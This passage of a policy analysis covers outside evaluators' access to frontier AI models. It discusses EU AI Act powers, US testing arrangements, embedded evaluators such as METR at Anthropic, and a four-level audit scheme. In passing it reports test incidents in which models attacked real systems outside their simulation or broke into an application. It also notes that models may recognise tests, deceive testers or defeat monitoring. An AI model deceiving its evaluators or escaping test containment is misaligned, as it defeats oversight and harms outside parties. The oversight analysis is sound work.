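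Developers also may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their tests of released models if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Normally, that procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing. Using that requirement to block findings about a released model indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

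### What counts as adequate access

The Code's glossary does not define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Best practice is what developers generally accept as working best, while the state of the art goes further, to the forefront of research. A developer and an evaluator could therefore use this definition to support very different levels of access.

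Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 (black-box access) as best practice, AL2 (grey-box access) as the state of the art, and AL3 (white-box access) as the more innovative option. They suggest AL2 when there is a significant jump in capability. They suggest AL3 when the jump is even larger, when a release decision depends on the evaluation, or when privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safer. They expect the three standards to change over time.

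This reading is useful but unofficial, and other parts of the Code suggest a stricter minimum. Its first recital states that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out what a model can do and for reducing the risk that it deceives its testers, and gives fine-tuning as an example. Fine-tuning requires more than black-box access, so an evaluator could argue that AL1 is not enough for a new frontier model.

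The developer's best argument for refusing deeper access is probably security. Appendix 3.4 directs developers to consider the risks of deeper access when they decide what is adequate, but also to take suitable security measures. This suggests that they should look for a safer way to provide the access before refusing it. The AI Office could settle much of this argument by publishing guidance, since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with it.

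### If a developer offers black-box access only

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is about to release a model much more capable than its last one. An evaluator wants to test whether the model would deceive its users, and asks for access to the model's internal activations in case it recognises the test. The developer offers 20 business days of access through the ordinary API, without the chain of thought or a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

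That falls short even of AL1, which includes both. If the developer added both, it could claim to be following best practice. The evaluator could answer that a large jump in capability calls for more access, and that the developer's own staff used activations to look for signs of deception.

Several people could take up the objection:

| Who objects | Under which text | With what effect |
|---|---|---|
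| The evaluator | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code | It can turn down the work or inform the AI Office, but the Code gives it no clear way to force the developer to provide more |
| A company that builds products on the model | Article 89 of the AI Act | It can complain that the developer has broken the Act, and the Commission decides whether to act |
| The scientific panel | Article 90 | It can issue an alert about systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation |
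| The AI Office | The Code, then Articles 91 and 92 | It can ask for the developer's reasons, reject the Code as proof of compliance, or have the Commission request access for an evaluation |

The AI Office should learn of the dispute even if the evaluator doesn't report it. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a report describing the access it gave to its internal teams and to outside evaluators. Officials could see from this report that the developer's staff had access to the model's activations while the outside evaluators had only an API.

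The Commission could not fine the developer simply for departing from a voluntary code. It would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, for instance by evaluating the model inadequately. Requesting the activations under Article 92 would be much simpler, because the developer would then face a fine for refusing.

The original evaluator might gain nothing from that request, because the Commission would receive the activations for its own evaluation and could appoint somebody else to study them. The model might also be on sale by then, since one evaluator's poor access is unlikely to justify the interim measures that could delay a release. The evaluator's bargaining power comes mainly from the developer's wish to avoid an investigation. If the developer had not signed the Code, the evaluator would have even less to rely on, although the Commission's powers would be the same.

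### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to send written questions. In a speech on 14 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission reports that the panel was holding a special meeting about losing control of AI models.

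Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic and linked the requests to the summer's testing accidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and about whether they affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

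By that account, the Commission had not yet requested access to either company's models, but it may still do so. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the main condition for an evaluation to check compliance. The July regulation also lets it use its investigative powers before opening formal proceedings.

### The research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the accidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. In October, lawyers argued that the exemption put the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources replied that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

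The lawyers' reading of the exemption is more natural, since the exemption expressly mentions testing. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, so it fits poorly with models that attacked real systems when they were supposed to stay in a simulation.

The Commission's better argument concerns the models that the companies later sold. A developer has to assess the risks of a model it places on the market, and much of that work happens before release. If a test went badly wrong because the developer had underestimated the model, the accident could be evidence of an inadequate assessment. The Code supports this view, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. However,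 the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act.

Whether the exemption applies could differ from one incident to another. It would not apply if the model was already on the market when a tester ran it.

The exemption is probably a bigger obstacle to fines than to access. Even if the Commission cannot punish a company for what happened in a test, it can evaluate the company's released models for systemic risk without alleging a breach. It would find it harder to evaluate a model the developer never released, such as the internal research model that broke into one company's application during Anthropic's tests.

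## US access arrangements and proposals for evaluators inside labs

The 2002 US antitrust judgment against Microsoft let the company withhold some security interfaces under section III.J, but it also required Microsoft to admit outside inspectors, a Technical Committee of three experts set up to help enforce the judgment. The committee had a legal basis because Microsoft consented to the judgment and a court entered it, whereas the EU's monitoring trustee later failed for lack of one. No such order covers AI developers, who largely set the terms of access for outside evaluators. American politicians and companies disagree about whether the law should change that.

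### The Microsoft Technical Committee

The plaintiffs (the US government and several states) chose one member of the committee that inspected Microsoft, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Under the terms set by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, neither side could veto the other's choice. Each could object only if the person had a conflict of interest or was not an expert in software design and programming, and the court settled any dispute.

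Unless both sides agreed otherwise, a committee member could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, or served as an expert in litigation for or against Microsoft. After leaving, members had to wait two years before doing other work for Microsoft or its competitors.

Microsoft paid the committee members' fees and expenses, on terms the plaintiffs approved. To contest a bill, it had to prove to the court that the amount was unreasonable. It also had to give the committee a permanent office on its Redmond campus and cover members' legal liabilities, except those arising from misconduct such as gross negligence or bad faith.

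In return for this protection and independence, the members agreed to report only to the plaintiffs, Microsoft and the court, and to make no public statements about their work. They could interview staff, copy documents, and use any system or enter any building that Microsoft's employees could, which comes close to access parity. They could also study the source code under Microsoft's standard confidentiality agreement.

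A software company that found Microsoft had left an interface undocumented could complain to the committee, which could keep the company's name secret. The committee would investigate, meet Microsoft's compliance officer and, if the complaint was justified, propose a remedy to Microsoft and the plaintiffs. If Microsoft refused, the plaintiffs could go to court, but they could not use the committee's findings as evidence or call its members to testify. They would have to prove the breach again, using their own powers to inspect documents and code. This restriction slowed enforcement but presumably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to the committee.

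The committee's reports were confidential, so it is hard to tell how much it achieved. Compliance with the judgment was slow. In August 2006, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006) asked the court to extend the provisions on communications protocols, which let other companies' products exchange data with Windows, by two years to November 2009. Microsoft was still rewriting the technical documentation, and the motion would keep a named senior executive in charge until the work was finished. The 2009 version of the judgment moved the expiry date to May 2011.

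Inspectors who had Microsoft's source code and an office on its campus could not make the company produce adequate documentation within four years. But the plaintiffs might have found the documentation harder to judge without experts who could compare it with the code.

### The government's voluntary testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The government has kept the terms secret. In August, Londoño (2026) wrote in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, who the government's "trusted partners" are, or who gets early access. In early November, The Information reported that the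 administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But definitions of terms such as "covered model" would be fairly safe to publish. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had political connections, and a developer whose model fails may suspect that it failed for lack of those connections.

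The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can formally decline to take part and release its model anyway. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

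Neither event proves that developers need permission, because export controls are a separate legal power and OpenAI agreed to a request. But a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market for 19 days has good reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" test. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders can't check how free a developer is to refuse.

### The White House accord

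On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

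The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

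These are promises to hire auditors, with no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of its paperwork. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments of AI and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair when each developer hires its own auditor.

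### What state laws require

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. These provisions do not require developers to give evaluators access, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

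New York's RAISE Act also does not seem to require outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly, and describes this as going further than either state's law.

In November 2026, California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation.

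### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for stronger rules several times in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he argued Trump's order should go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's policy proposal from the same month would have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

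Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed putting evaluators inside the labs. Each frontier company would give an outside team continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement and called on governments to require it of other companies.

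The proposal depends on evaluators being inside the labs before anything goes wrong. If developers agree to slow down, somebody has to confirm that they have. An evaluator who can see the training runs might be able to tell how quickly a developer is training its next model, which a test of a finished model can't show.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training. Testing and embedding are separate elements because they catch different failures. A tester can measure whether a model is dangerous, and an embedded evaluator can notice that staff have ignored the result.

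Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks had already dismissed fears about AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

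The charge has some substance. Anthropic already has evaluators inside, so a law modelled on its own practice would require little change from it, while competitors would have to catch up. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. But embedded evaluators would expose Anthropic to scrutiny it could no longer end at will, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to want. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most advanced developers and barring those developers from choosing their own evaluators. If Congress does nothing, developers will keep more control over who inspects them than they would under such a law.

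### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October, is the first real trial of embedded evaluation. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices and uses Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, among others. Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

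A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

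The objection about authority is the strongest one against Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and Microsoft couldn't dismiss the Technical Committee. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence that social ties haven't silenced it, but this doesn't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a major release.

A stricter rule on social ties would exclude some qualified evaluators, because few people understand frontier models and many of them know each other. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise matters as much as access. She also wants tests that others can repeat, which would reduce the need to trust any particular evaluator.

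### An auditing scheme with four levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, and because a safe model offers little protection if thieves can easily copy it.

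Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how far people can rely on the audit's conclusion. The AAL depends on access and other factors, so it differs from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues (AL1 to AL3).

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, including the chain of thought; some internal information | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
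| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

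Suppose a developer claims that it completed every safety check before releasing a model. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly read the checklist and take the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor would interview the staff who signed the checklist and rerun some of the tests. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow the release decision as the company made it. At AAL-4, the auditor would also use hardware records to look for a second model that the company had trained in secret.

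Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet possible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but AAL-2 would be cheap for a leading developer, so cost is a poor reason to refuse it. A small company might struggle to pay, which makes Sacks's worry about capture more convincing if the rules also cover small companies.

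METR's position inside Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. Its employee-like access goes beyond what AAL-1 requires and probably beyond much of AAL-2. But an AAL-3 auditor would also have the authority to examine anything and would give its unredacted report to an oversight body.

Under the scheme, if a developer withholds something without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that it treats the refusal as a sign of trouble, much as financial auditors do. This gives the auditor some power without a court order, but only if customers, insurers or regulators care about the audit's conclusion. Otherwise, the developer can accept a bad report and carry on withholding.

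AI companies change their products often, so an audit certificate would also lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changed, such as the model or its filters. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger this.

### Independence and the case for government auditors

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. A stricter ban might exclude too many experts, because people who have worked at AI companies often own shares they can't easily sell.

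An auditing firm would also have to avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but with so few frontier developers, AI auditors may need a higher one. The firm would have to keep auditing separate from consulting, which matters for companies like Accenture that sell both. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

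The scheme forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor with a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer, because it may lose next year's contract, or its access, after a harsh report. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would therefore have to pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such payment models at all levels by the end of 2026. The White House accord, under which companies hire their own auditors, seems to be moving in the opposite direction.

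They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, which would answer Desai's question. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations could gain business from the scheme, though the proposed limits on payment and shareholding would also restrict them.

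A government could do the evaluations itself instead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this option in comments on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before each release. With only about five frontier labs, it argued, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, developers could simply wait for the deadline to pass. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments have enough skill and capacity.

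### Selection, payment, publication and liability

The arrangements differ most clearly in who holds power over the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the public may learn | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Technical Committee | Plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one member each, and those two choose the third | Microsoft, on terms the plaintiffs approve | Nothing from the members | Microsoft covers members' liabilities, except for serious misconduct |
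| Government testing framework | The government | Undisclosed | Neither criteria nor results | Unclear |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | No published rule on reports | Presumably a matter for each contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and rules out financial dependence | METR's conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions | Presumably a matter for their contract |
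| Anthropic's June proposal | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Government and industry ensure that evaluators have funding | A published review | No specific rule for evaluators |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Usually the developer, on standard terms; independent selection at AAL-4 | The developer at lower levels, someone else from AAL-3 | A summary or redacted report | Auditors for leaks, with some protection for good-faith work |

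The Technical Committee did best on member selection and worst on publication. It could work without publishing because it reported to governments that could take Microsoft to court. METR reports to no one with that kind of power over Anthropic, so it depends on the public to act on its findings, and redactions weaken its work more than they would have weakened the committee's. METR can at least disclose that Anthropic has removed something, which the committee's members had no right to do.

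Liability has had much less attention than independence. An evaluator can wrongly call a model safe, leak a developer's secrets, or let a model attack someone during a test. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on leaks, which they would deter with confidentiality agreements, contractual liability and professional penalties. On mistaken approvals, Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable after the government had cleared its model. A developer shielded by clearance would have less reason to look for problems the government had missed.

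Microsoft's promise to cover the committee's liabilities is a useful precedent for accidents. If a small evaluator carelessly left a test machine online and a model damaged a stranger's business, similar terms would require the developer to pay, unless the evaluator's conduct amounted to gross negligence or worse. The business would be more likely to recover its losses, and the developer would have a strong reason to check the network before the test. Because the evaluator might take less care if it were covered, a developer could reasonably ask it to pay the first part of any loss.

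### Researchers who test without an invitation

Some researchers test AI models through ordinary accounts, without asking the developer. The company doesn't select or pay them and can't redact their work, so they avoid most of the conflicts of interest that invited evaluators face. But they get no privileged access, and they may be penalized for testing effectively.

A researcher testing whether a model's safeguards against writing malware can be bypassed has to send the same requests an attacker would. Developers' usage rules commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and an automated filter may close her account before she finishes. She may also fear a lawsuit, or a claim under US computer-crime law that her access was unauthorised.

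A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow certain rules. In the best-known version, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

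Developers can object that an attacker would also claim to be a researcher, which is a reason to attach conditions, such as requiring researchers to register beforehand or to report flaws privately before publishing them. But if the developer alone approved registrations, it could turn away its critics, and researchers would lose much of the independence that makes them useful.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers and developers create "targeted" safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which a victim has nobody to claim against. For example, a safe harbour could protect a researcher from the developer's claims but not from claims by a third party whose systems the test damaged.

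The EU's Code of Practice provides a limited safe harbour by banning retaliation, but the ban may not protect a researcher whom the developer has never accepted as an evaluator.
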